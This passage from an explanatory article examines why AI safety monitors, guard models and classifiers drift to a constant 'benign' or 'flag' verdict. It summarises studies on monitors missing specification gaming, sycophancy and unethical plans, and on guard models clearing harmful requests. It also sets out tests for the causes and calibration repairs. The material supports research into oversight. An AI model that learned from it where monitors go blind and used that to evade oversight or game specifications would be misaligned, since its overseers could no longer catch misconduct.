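Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to be a better monitor. They trained several versions, each on a different kind of example, and tested every version on every kind. The table shows the original model and two of the trained versions. Each cell gives the miss rate, the false alarm rate and J.

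| Test cases | Before training | Trained on insecure code | Trained on sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.59 / 0.29 / 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.21 / 0.67 / 0.12 |
| Harmful answers | 0.17 / 0.51 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.02 / 0.93 / 0.05 |
| Sycophantic answers | 0.54 / 0.05 / 0.41 | 0.57 / 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.05 / 0.66 / 0.29 |
| Sycophantic reasoning | 0.62 / 0.06 / 0.32 | 0.69 / 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.85 / 0.13 |
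| Specification gaming, code | 0.49 / 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.86 / 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.89 / 0.04 |
| Specification gaming, questions | 0.33 / 0.11 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.01 / 0.64 / 0.35 |

Before training, the monitor barely distinguished insecure programs from secure ones. Training on labelled programs cut its miss rate from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03. But for programs that gamed their specification instead of containing a security flaw, the miss rate rose from 0.49 to 0.86 after training.

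The miss rate alone exaggerates how much skill the monitor lost. In all five rows for cases outside its training, it flagged fewer bad cases and also fewer good ones. In four of those rows, J changed by no more than 0.03. On specification gaming in code, J fell from 0.16 to 0.08, but that test has only about 150 pairs, so the fall could be chance. The monitor seems to have kept most of what skill it had on unfamiliar cases but become more likely to answer "benign" by default.

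Training on sycophantic answers moved the default the other way, toward flagging. The monitor missed few bad answers of any kind, but its false alarm rate ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the kinds of case. It also lost skill, with J falling in five of the six rows, including the row for the kind of case it was trained on. The researchers did not require balanced pairs for training, so an excess of bad examples may have contributed.

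Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model twice the size, Qwen3-8B. After training on insecure code, it missed 90% of the specification gaming in code and raised false alarms on 1% of the honest solutions. After training on sycophantic answers, it did learn to recognise them. J rose from 0.36 to 0.66, and the false alarm rate was 18%. The tendency to flag everything appeared mainly on less familiar material, where the model flagged 76% of secure programs and 79% of honest solutions to the programming tasks with loopholes.

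After training on all the available data, which included no specification gaming, the smaller model missed 70% of the gaming in code, up from 49% before training. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise. But false alarms fell from 35% to 7%, so J rose slightly, from 0.16 to 0.23. The training did not make this monitor worse at telling gamed code from honest code, but someone who kept the same threshold would catch less of the gaming.

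The same thing can happen with much simpler classifiers. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that score a prompt mainly by its words and letter sequences. They used prompts from four public collections for training and five others for testing. The classifiers confidently labelled 72% of the harmful prompts in the new collections as benign. Words that never occurred in training carry almost no weight, so an unfamiliar prompt gives such a classifier little evidence of harm. About half of the training prompts were harmful, so the classifiers did not default to "benign" simply because it was the most common label in training.

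Majhi and colleagues built a system that passes uncertain prompts to a stronger model, but most of these errors never reached the stronger model because they were made with confidence.

### Guard models on plain requests

The simplest check for a guard model is an undisguised harmful request. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tried about 30 such requests in each of 11 categories of harm. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, flagged none in nine categories and one request in each of the other two. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged none in six categories and never more than 20% in the rest. Both had false alarm rates below 1%, but LLM Guard's was low only because it labelled almost everything safe. When a tool flags none of 30 requests in a category, its true detection rate there could still be as high as about 10%.

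Another Meta model, Llama Guard 4, did better, but its results varied by category. It caught 87% of the requests about fraud and 43% of those about violating privacy. General-purpose models of the time caught more in most categories when given a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign.

By 2026 the best guards had caught up with general models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested current systems on 1,100 unambiguously harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, set to treat "controversial" as harmful, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests with no false alarms, giving a Youden's J of 0.95. The open general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, and the difference was not significant. The guards Granite Guardian and PolyGuard caught about 93%. On harmful replies, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 95.8%, again with no false alarms.

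A guard that gave every request the same answer could not have produced these results. But the requests are not matched pairs, so a guard that reacted to alarming topics or to the style of the text could also score well. Waibl and colleagues found signs that style affected scores in an early run. The small model Ministral 3B caught a suspiciously high 97% of the harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had written. After the researchers paraphrased those requests, its catch rate fell to 94%, while other systems' scores barely changed.

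A medical test gives better evidence that classifiers are not judging by topic, because its harmless queries are also clinical. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, each blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones and ShieldGemma 1.3%, so J, the difference between the two block rates, was at least 0.91 for Llama Guard and 0.96 for ShieldGemma.

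Some popular tests can't distinguish a good safety classifier from one that always answers "unsafe". *RealGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 99.5% for Llama Guard 3 on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful and a constant "unsafe" would score 100%. On ToxicChat, whose real user prompts are mostly harmless, its F1 is 54%. Part of that drop comes from the smaller share of harmful prompts. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 97% if every prompt were harmful, but only 75% if 8% were.

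### Predicting misconduct from its early steps

The 8% figure also appears in *PreAct-Bench*, the test in which monitors see a plan only up to its first openly unethical step. The benchmark has 1,000 plans across five areas, in matched ethical and unethical versions of the same task. In one example, a university department publishes its admission criteria, revises the weights in its scoring sheet and discusses which applicants suit which staff. Each step looks legitimate, but in the unethical version the steps help the department admit favoured candidates later.

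The researchers calculated precision as if 8% of plans were unethical, roughly the share of malicious requests in real chatbot conversations. They acknowledge that AI systems may misbehave at a different rate.

| Monitor | Unethical plans missed | Precision at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.8% | 44.5% |
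| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 44.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 52.3% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.1% | 89.6% |

The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven meets both conditions, though Qwen3-30B without reasoning comes close. Other cut-offs could be chosen, and all seven monitors respond to the plans to some degree.

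GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms and has a J of 0.69. Gemma3-27B has about the same J, but roughly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. At a low base rate, two monitors with equal J can therefore create very different amounts of work for the people who check the flags.

Reasoning made both Qwen models flag less often. In Liu and Gao's code tests, reasoning made a DeepSeek model flag more often, so its effect on the default depends on the model or the task. When GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind the missed plans, it found that the models had most often judged each step separately or trusted a procedure because it looked official.

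A constant answer again scores well on F1. Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning scored 0.667 in all five areas, which is the score for always answering "unethical". That is higher than the average for GPT-4o (0.613) or gpt-oss-120b (0.455). The researchers also ran the monitors on only the first 40% of the visible steps, which should lower the scores of a model that uses those steps. Qwen3-0.6B's scores changed by no more than 0.002, while those of Qwen3-30B without reasoning fell from 0.58–0.88 to 0.21–0.34.

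People averaged an F1 of 0.907 on a sample of the plans, which suggests that the early steps do contain usable signs. This average somewhat overstates how well people do, because the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3. Agreement among the remaining annotators was only moderate.

### When the guard's policy has no such category

The guard models did far worse than the people. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard had average F1 scores of 0.18 to 0.26, which implies that they cleared most of the unethical plans. Yet one of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, caught 95% of plainly harmful requests in the tests by Waibl and colleagues.

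A developer could reply that the guard worked as designed, because it was not built to predict misconduct. Its policy lists kinds of harmful content, and the early steps of these plans contain none. The results on complete plans support this reply, since Qwen3Guard-8B scored between 0.70 and 1.00 once the openly unethical steps were visible.

The reply is also plausible for LLM Guard and Prompt Guard. Their developers meant them mainly to detect attempts to manipulate a model, and Mariaccia and colleagues found that both recognise some known manipulation patterns. Their failure to flag plain harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that they learned to say "safe" by habit. Mariaccia and colleagues answer that filters in real use face every kind of misuse, so buyers need to know how a tool performs outside its speciality. That is a good reason to publish the result, but it doesn't show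 why the tools failed to flag the requests.

Disagreement about what counts as harmful can look like a learned default. All 12 systems that Mariaccia and colleagues tested caught less than half of the requests in the expert advice category, and GPT-4 caught 30%. The systems probably applied a narrower definition of harmful advice than the researchers did, since it is unlikely that so many different systems had each learned a default for this one subject.

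Some results have more than one possible explanation. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful medical queries, with almost no false alarms. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* suggests that the service's training did not cover medical harm well, but a policy without a suitable category would produce the same pattern. In *AgentHazard* (2026), which tests guards on harmful computer tasks split into steps, three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%. The paper takes the similarity as a sign that the training data, not model size, is the limit, but a gap in the policy could also produce similar rates at all three sizes. J can't be calculated from these figures without the false alarm rate.

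A tester can start by checking whether the guard's written policy lists the category of harm. If it does, and the guard still clears harmful cases and their harmless counterparts at the same rate, an omission from the policy can't explain the missed cases. If the category is missing and the guard accepts written instructions, the tester can add a definition and run the same pairs again. A rise in J would mean that the guard could detect the harm but had no instruction to flag it. If J stays near zero, adding a definition is not enough, and the owner needs a different classifier or more training for that category.

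## Finding the cause of the default answer

A low J shows that a model's verdicts carry little information about the cases, but it doesn't explain why. Four causes can produce the same run of "normal" verdicts:

- The threshold is too high for the scores that the model gives.
- Training rewarded the model for matching the label frequencies, and it falls back on them when it can't use the evidence.
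- The model encodes the evidence internally but doesn't use it in its answer.
- The right answer is rare in the text that the model learned from, so the model seldom produces it.

Each cause needs a different repair. For example, lowering the threshold of a model whose scores are unrelated to the cases raises the false alarm rate as much as it raises the catch rate.

### Scores that never reach the threshold

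The easiest check needs only the model's scores on labelled cases. If the area under the ROC curve is well above 0.5 but the verdict never changes, the scores separate positive from harmless cases and the decision rule doesn't use that information.

One model gives 8% to every scan with the shadow and almost 0% to the others. Each of the 20 abnormal scans scores higher than 931 of the 980 normal ones and ties with the other 49. The area under the ROC curve is therefore (931 + 49/2)/980, or 0.975, but J is zero at a 50% threshold because no scan scores above 8%.

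What counts as "well above 0.5" depends on the number of cases. With 20 abnormal and 980 normal scans, scores unrelated to the scans would give an area between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of tests. With 100 of each, the range would be about 0.42 to 0.58. Differences in question wording can also raise the area, as they did for MedGemma-27B-text. The tester should therefore compare only cases with the same question.

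Many language models give only a verdict. A tester can often get a score by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Otherwise, the tester can ask for a percentage, or repeat the question many times and count how often the model flags the case.

The same check can rule out the threshold as the cause. Cichoń and Dmitruk scored six code-reviewing models by the probability of "yes". These scores ranked flawed and repaired functions no better than chance, so no threshold would have separated the two reliably.

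### What training rewards when a model can't use the evidence

Most classifiers learn by minimising *cross-entropy*, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Suppose a model ignores its input and gives every case the same probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. If label i makes up a share πᵢ of the training cases, the average loss is

L = −Σ πᵢ log qᵢ

The probabilities must add up to 1. To find the minimum under that condition, add λ(Σqᵢ − 1) to the loss and set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero:

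−πᵢ/qᵢ + λ = 0, so qᵢ = πᵢ/λ

The qᵢ and the πᵢ each sum to 1, so λ = 1 and qᵢ = πᵢ. The loss is convex, so this is the minimum, and the best constant output is the list of label frequencies.

For the 1,000 scans, that means giving each a 2% probability of being abnormal. Every scan then comes out as "normal" at any threshold above 2%.

This solution is attractive because it removes most of the loss. A model that gives both labels 50% has a loss of 1 bit per scan. Giving 2% and 98% every time cuts it to 0.141 bits, and a perfect model would cut it to zero. A model can therefore make 86% of the possible improvement by learning one number, without reading a scan.

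If a model learns nothing in training that separates the classes, its best option is to give the same answer in every case. This probably happened to the code classifiers whose default flipped after rebalancing. A model that did learn to separate the classes can still fall back on a default answer when a case is unlike its training data.

### Drifting back to the constant on unfamiliar cases

Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested this second possibility in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023; published at a conference in 2024). They trained neural networks on eight datasets and then gave them less familiar inputs.

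| Dataset | Training inputs | Less familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Small photographs | The same kind of photographs, artificially corrupted |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Photographs | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome | Product images | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | Some subclasses of each class | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | Some subclasses of each class | Other subclasses of the same classes |
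| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images | Skin images from patients in different countries |
| UTKFace | Faces, for predicting age | Blurred faces |
| WILDS Amazon | Product reviews | Reviews by other users |

Unfamiliarity was measured by how easily a simple classifier could learn to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more unfamiliar the inputs, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to the best constant. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

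Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by learned weights and adds *bias terms*, which are the same for every input. The products are large when the features line up with the weights, as they do for familiar inputs. Features from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the products shrink from layer to layer until the bias terms determine most of the output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues set the features to zero in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, and found that the output was close to the best constant output.

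For example, suppose the last layer of a simplified scan classifier adds a bias of −3.89, the log of the odds 1 to 49, to a signal from the scan. A familiar abnormal scan gives a signal of 6, which makes the probability of abnormality 89%. If an equally abnormal scan from an unfamiliar machine gives a signal of only 1.5, the probability is 8%. With no signal, it is 2%, the base rate.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that the training cases closest to the decision boundary determine its final bias. The bias matches the overall label frequencies only if those cases have the same mix of labels, so the default won't always equal the base rate.

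The researchers found two exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant, and its features grew instead of shrinking. Random specks on the faces in UTKFace also moved the outputs away from the constant, towards higher ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar case can therefore cause a confident false alarm if it contains something that resembles a sign the network has learned to detect.

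The evidence is weaker for text than for images. For the Amazon reviews, the only text dataset, the researchers kept just the unfamiliar reviews that the model had classified wrongly. Wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence, so this selection alone could have brought the outputs closer to the constant.

A further experiment shows that the training objective determines the default answer. In four of the image datasets, an answer earned +1 if correct and −4 if wrong, and abstaining earned 0. Some networks learned to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction leads a network to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Networks trained as ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct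 label in their training.

In *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues expect networks to drift to a constant when the input has many dimensions and the architecture limits the size of the output or of the signals inside the network. Without such limits, outputs can grow indefinitely. They trained a small network to compute x² for values between −3 and 3, and at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

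A scan classifier or a language model fits the description of a network whose output drifts to a constant. But limiting the output doesn't guarantee that it will drift to the base rate, because a probability can also go to 100%. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks became arbitrarily confident far from their training data. They consider drift to a constant more dangerous in some respects than runaway outputs, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion. A monitor's steady stream of "no concerns" would be an example of such a value.

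### The same default in a language model

The networks in the 2023 experiments were small by current standards. The largest, including ResNet50 and DistilBERT, had tens of millions of parameters. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the model answered it before *fine-tuning* (additional training).

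They first fine-tuned two versions of the model on multiple-choice questions. In the first version's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the answers to familiar questions were spread the same way, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both versions favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version moved towards giving each letter a 25% probability, and the second towards giving B and C 50% each.

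Unlike the small networks, Llama 2 fell back on the label frequencies of the unfamiliar training examples, not those of the whole training set. The researchers' explanation is that the model can already connect familiar questions with their answers, so only the unfamiliar examples train its response to questions it can't answer. An owner who checks only the overall balance of labels could therefore miss the source of the default answer.

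The default answer also depended on the rewards in reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so guessing among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining earned −3, but increasingly abstained when abstaining earned 0.

The experiment closest to monitoring used models trained to judge whether an answer to a question was correct. Half of the familiar training examples were correct and half were incorrect. When all the unfamiliar examples were correct, the models increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as correct, and when all were incorrect, they increasingly rated them as incorrect. A monitor could acquire a "no concerns" default in the same way if most of the difficult cases in its training data were labelled "harmless", perhaps because the labellers had missed the harm.

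Kang, Wallace and colleagues changed only the labels of the unfamiliar examples, so their result is good evidence that those labels determine Llama 2's default answer. But Llama 2 is old by late 2026, and the questions tested knowledge rather than the ability to read a scan or a log.

To test whether the training objective causes the default, a tester can group labelled cases by how unfamiliar they are and compare the average scores of positive and harmless cases in each group. If the scores are far apart on familiar cases but converge on unfamiliar ones, the model is falling back on a default. If the value they converge to matches the label frequencies of the difficult training examples, that would suggest the training objective is the cause. An owner who can retrain the model can test this more strongly by changing those labels and checking whether the default changes to match.

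### Evidence the model encodes but doesn't use

A model's internal activations may distinguish cases that its answers do not. Researchers can test for this by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the activations, while leaving the model itself unchanged.

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (September 2026) applied probes to models that answer questions about medical images. They recorded the activations at the last input token in every layer, trained a probe for each layer on up to 1,000 labelled examples, and used separate examples to choose the best layer. For two models, they also trained some probes with every image replaced by a blank one and others with each question paired with the wrong image. The table gives accuracies on two question sets, SLAKE and VQA-RAD.

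| Model and questions | Model's written answer | Probe, real image | Probe, blank image | Probe, wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

With a blank image, the probes were right 67% to 68% of the time, because they could learn which answers usually go with which questions. An accuracy of 68% would therefore not show that the activations contain anything about the image. Real images raised accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points, so the activations contain some usable information from the image.

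It is less clear how much of that information the models failed to use. The probes beat the written answers by 6 to 13 points, but the probes were trained on labelled examples from the same collection, while the models were given none. Part of the probes' lead may come from learning patterns specific to that collection.

The probes' lead over the written answers was largest on PATH-VQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about pathology images, where the probes reached 86% for both models, compared with 59% to 60% for the written answers. This lead is also the hardest to interpret, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues give the blank-image and wrong-image results only for the other two sets. When they fine-tuned two models on labelled examples, the written answers matched the probe's accuracy on PATH-VQA but not on SLAKE or VQA-RAD. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use information they had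 already encoded, or to rely on patterns in the dataset, which the probe could also have learned in training.

The researchers also tested whether the models were failing to use evidence or just having trouble wording their answers. For three models, they ignored the written answer and took the option the model gave the highest probability. Average accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.4%, while the probes reached 78.6%. Most of the gap between the written answers and the probes therefore did not come from wording.

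The probes did not transfer well to other datasets. A probe trained on PATH-VQA with the small model InternVL3-1B scored 82% on that dataset but 57% on each of the others. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute this drop to visual patterns specific to pathology. The drop would also occur if the probe had mostly learned which answers were common in PATH-VQA.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model's answer depends on it. A failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a form a simple classifier can't read.

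Matched pairs make a probe more convincing. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a probe of this kind on the activations of models reviewing code. The two functions in each pair are so alike that quirks of the dataset can explain much less of the probe's success.

### Right answers that are rare in text

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of one. By the derivation above, if it had to give the same output every time, its best output would be the frequency of each token in its training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found individual neurons that move the output towards or away from these frequencies. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the output was closer to these frequencies when the model was less certain.

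How often a condition appears in text is different from its base rate among actual cases. A hospital may often see a condition that writers seldom mention, or the reverse. When the task is to reverse a list of words, the input fully determines the answer, so it shouldn't matter how common the resulting text is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, argued that it does matter, and traced this to the models' origins in next-word prediction.

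A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did better than earlier ones, but it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the examples and tasks were more probable. Reasoning may reduce the effect further in current models, but a result from 2024 can't show by how much.

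Jiang, Fu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in diagnosis in *One Score, Two Decisions* (August 2026). They gave 15 language models the recorded findings of 2,000 real patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for a ranked list of diseases. The table shows how often the correct disease came first. "Ultra-rare" diseases affect fewer than one person in 100,000, and "less rare" ones affect at least that many.

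| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The matching program contains no language model, and its 25.6% accuracy suggests that the findings often point to the right ultra-rare disease. But that figure is uncertain because one curator created nearly all the patient records and wrote many of the disease profiles. When the researchers removed every profile entry supported by the patient's own source publication, accuracy fell to 5.2%. Accuracy was 23.0% on 243 ultra-rare cases from three independent collections, which supports the higher figure.

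The size of the drop depends heavily on a few well-known diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 405 of the 1,167 less rare cases in the full collection. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases falls from about 40% to about 10%. They are then 2 to 6 times as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones, instead of 9 to 25 times.

Diseases that affect few people also tend to appear in few texts, so the researchers tried to separate the effects of the two. They used the number of patients with each disease in the collection as a rough measure of how much a model had read about it. When they compared diseases with the same number of patients, 95% of the gap remained. When they paired each less rare disease with an ultra-rare one of similar frequency in the collection, the gap was 107% of its original size. But there were only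 13 such pairs, and the number of patients is only a rough guide to what a model has read. They also cite a study that found no decline with prevalence and attributed its differences to how often each disease appears in PubMed, an index of medical papers. It is therefore still unclear whether rarity among patients or rarity in text causes the failure.

Correct use of base rates could also explain part of it. Almost half of the 2,000 patients had an ultra-rare disease, a far higher share than a doctor would normally see. If the findings fit both a common and an ultra-rare disease, a model that uses the real prevalence should name the common one first, but it would lose marks for this on this sample. The matching program ignores prevalence, which gives it an advantage here.

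Confidence scores can't fix this failure. If a share p of a model's first answers is correct and users accept only the most confident share c, at most p/c of the accepted answers can be correct. If 4.6% are correct and users accept 10%, that ceiling is 46%. On ultra-rare diseases, the confidence of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, but at most 43% of its accepted answers could be correct. A high area is evidence that the decision threshold is the cause only if the score measures whether the case is positive, and this score measured whether the model's chosen answer was right.

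A tester can check whether a model misses an answer because its wording is rare by keeping the case fixed and changing how the model has to express the answer. If the model never writes the name of a rare disease but reliably picks it over an equally plausible alternative when both appear as options, the rarity of the name is a likely reason for the misses. This cause matters more in written reports and reviews, where the alternatives to "no abnormality" are hundreds of less common phrases, than in a monitor that answers only "yes" or "no", since both words are common.

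### Which cause is most common in practice

Nobody appears to have run all these tests on one deployed system, and the evidence for each cause comes from different models and tasks, so it is unclear which cause dominates. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's activations or training data and have to rely on its scores and answers.

The causes can also occur together. Training may set a bias close to the base rate, unfamiliar cases may then give only a weak signal, and a threshold of 50% may hide that signal. In such a model, a lower threshold would help somewhat even though training was the main cause.

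LLaVA-Med-7B is an open model, but it is still unclear why it answered Yes to every X-ray question from Lotfinia and colleagues. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' probes on a model of that name, possibly a different version, averaged about 73% over their three sets of questions. The model's activations may therefore contain evidence that it doesn't use in its answers. But the 73% could also come largely from the questions, and there is no blank-image result for this model to rule that out.

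The tests are listed here from the cheapest to the most demanding, except that the last needs only the model's answers.

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too high | Constant verdict, but an area under the ROC curve well above 0.5 | Calculate the area on labelled cases with the same question |
| Training objective favours label frequencies | Scores of positive and harmless cases converge as cases become unfamiliar | Compare scores by familiarity, and compare the default with the labels of difficult training cases |
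| Evidence encoded but not used | Scores are near chance, but a probe does better than it does with blank or mismatched cases | Train probes on real, blank and mismatched cases, preferably with matched pairs |
| Right answer rare in text | Misses follow the rarity of the answer, even when the evidence is clear | Keep the case fixed and offer the rare answer beside an equally plausible common one |

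## Making the verdict depend on the case

If a model's only fault is a high threshold, it is easy to fix. If its scores contain no information about the case, it needs a different prompt, more training or a replacement. It makes sense to try the easiest fixes first, but most of them can change the model's usual answer from "normal" to "abnormal" without making it better at telling the two apart.

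The same check works for every repair. The owner sets aside labelled cases that played no part in the repair, then measures the catch rate and the false alarm rate on them before and after it. If both rates rise by the same amount, J is unchanged and the repair has only shifted the default.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

Suppose a case has a probability q of being positive, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F. Clearing the case has an expected cost of qM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. Flagging is cheaper when

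qM > (1 − q)F, which means q > F/(F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) analyses decisions of this kind, where one error is worse than the other. If both errors are equally bad, a scan should be flagged when the probability that it is abnormal exceeds 50%. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold falls to 1/501, or about 0.2%. With a base rate of 2%, an owner who weighs the errors this way should clear a scan only if it shows evidence at least ten times as common in normal scans as in abnormal ones.

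This repair suits a model whose scores are informative but never reach the threshold, such as the one that gives every scan with the shadow a score of 8%.

Lowering the threshold can reduce the total penalty for errors without making the verdict depend on the case. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 scans a probability of 2%, and a false alarm counts as 1 unit and a miss as 500. A threshold of 0.2% flags every scan, which reduces the total penalty from 10,000 to 980 but leaves J at zero. Flagging every scan is better than flagging none under those penalties, but it doesn't require a model.

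The rule also requires correct probabilities. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The model that gives 8% to scans with the shadow, when the correct figure is 29%, would then miss all 20 abnormal ones. A safer method is to try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. Teaching slides from SLDS LMU, a machine-learning group in Munich, give an example with German credit records. Lending to a bad risk costs three times as much as refusing a good one, so the formula sets the threshold for lending at a 75% probability of a good risk. For one common type of model, the threshold that cost least on the records was substantially different.

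### Correcting for a different base rate

Scores can also be wrong because positive cases are more or less common in use than they were in training. The correction is again a multiplication of odds:

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of a positive case in use) / (odds of a positive case in training)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans gives a scan a 90% probability of being abnormal, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of scans in practice are abnormal, the corrected odds are 9 to 49, a probability of 16%. The correction can also raise a probability. If a model trained with a 2% base rate is used in a clinic where 20% of scans are abnormal, a score of 8% becomes 52%.

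*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a system that predicts antibiotic resistance before the laboratory results arrive, offers this correction to hospitals with different resistance rates. The correction assumes that resistant cases look the same at every hospital, that susceptible cases do too, and that only their proportions differ. It keeps the patients' scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the area under the ROC curve. With enough labelled local cases, an owner could get the same verdicts by choosing a new threshold directly.

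A general language model may have no training base rate for the task, so *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses the model's average prediction on a sample of cases instead. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds a constant to the log-odds so that the average score matches the share of positive cases in a labelled pilot sample. But a matching average is weak evidence that the model is judging individual cases. If 2% of scans are positive and a model gives every scan 50%, this method changes every score to 2%, which is right on average but doesn't help distinguish positive scans from negative ones.

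Rebalancing the training data has a similar effect but takes more resources. It reversed the default of several code classifiers. Elkan proved how to change the proportion of negative training examples so that a standard classifier makes the right decisions given how serious each type of error is.

### Dividing out the answer to an empty case

A model may lean towards one answer because of the prompt or the label words. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that reversing the order of two examples in a prompt lowered a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 88.5% to 51.3%, close to chance.

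Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures the lean by giving the model the same prompt with "N/A" or nothing in place of the case. Suppose a monitor gives "harmful" a probability of 10% and "harmless" 90% when the case is empty, and 30% and 70% for a real case. Dividing each real-case probability by its value for the empty case gives 3 and 0.78. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 79% for "harmful", so the verdict changes from "harmless" to "harmful".

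The same division multiplies the odds of every case by nine, so any case that scored above 10% now scores above 50%. Contextual calibration therefore sets a threshold without using labelled cases.

This method has a drawback when positive cases are rare. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) points out that the method assumes an empty case should get equal probabilities for every label. If 2% of a monitor's cases are harmful, an empty case should get a 2% probability of being harmful. The division removes the real base rate along with the unwanted bias, so the owner has to restore the base rate before using a cost threshold. The owner can do this with the formula for changed base rates, using 50% as the training base rate.

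Zhao, Wallace and colleagues averaged a model's answers to three empty inputs, and used this to raise accuracy from 66.5% to 79.0% on film reviews and from 48.5% to 66.5% on news topics. When they used the word "the" as the empty input instead, accuracy reached only 69.1% on film reviews and 59.0% on news topics.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on balanced sets of film reviews and safety questions, using 20 pairs of label words. With eight examples in the prompt, they compared calibration methods on 86 combinations of model and label words. In 45, the model gave nearly all cases the same label, with accuracy close to chance. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 and broke 2 of the 41 that had worked.

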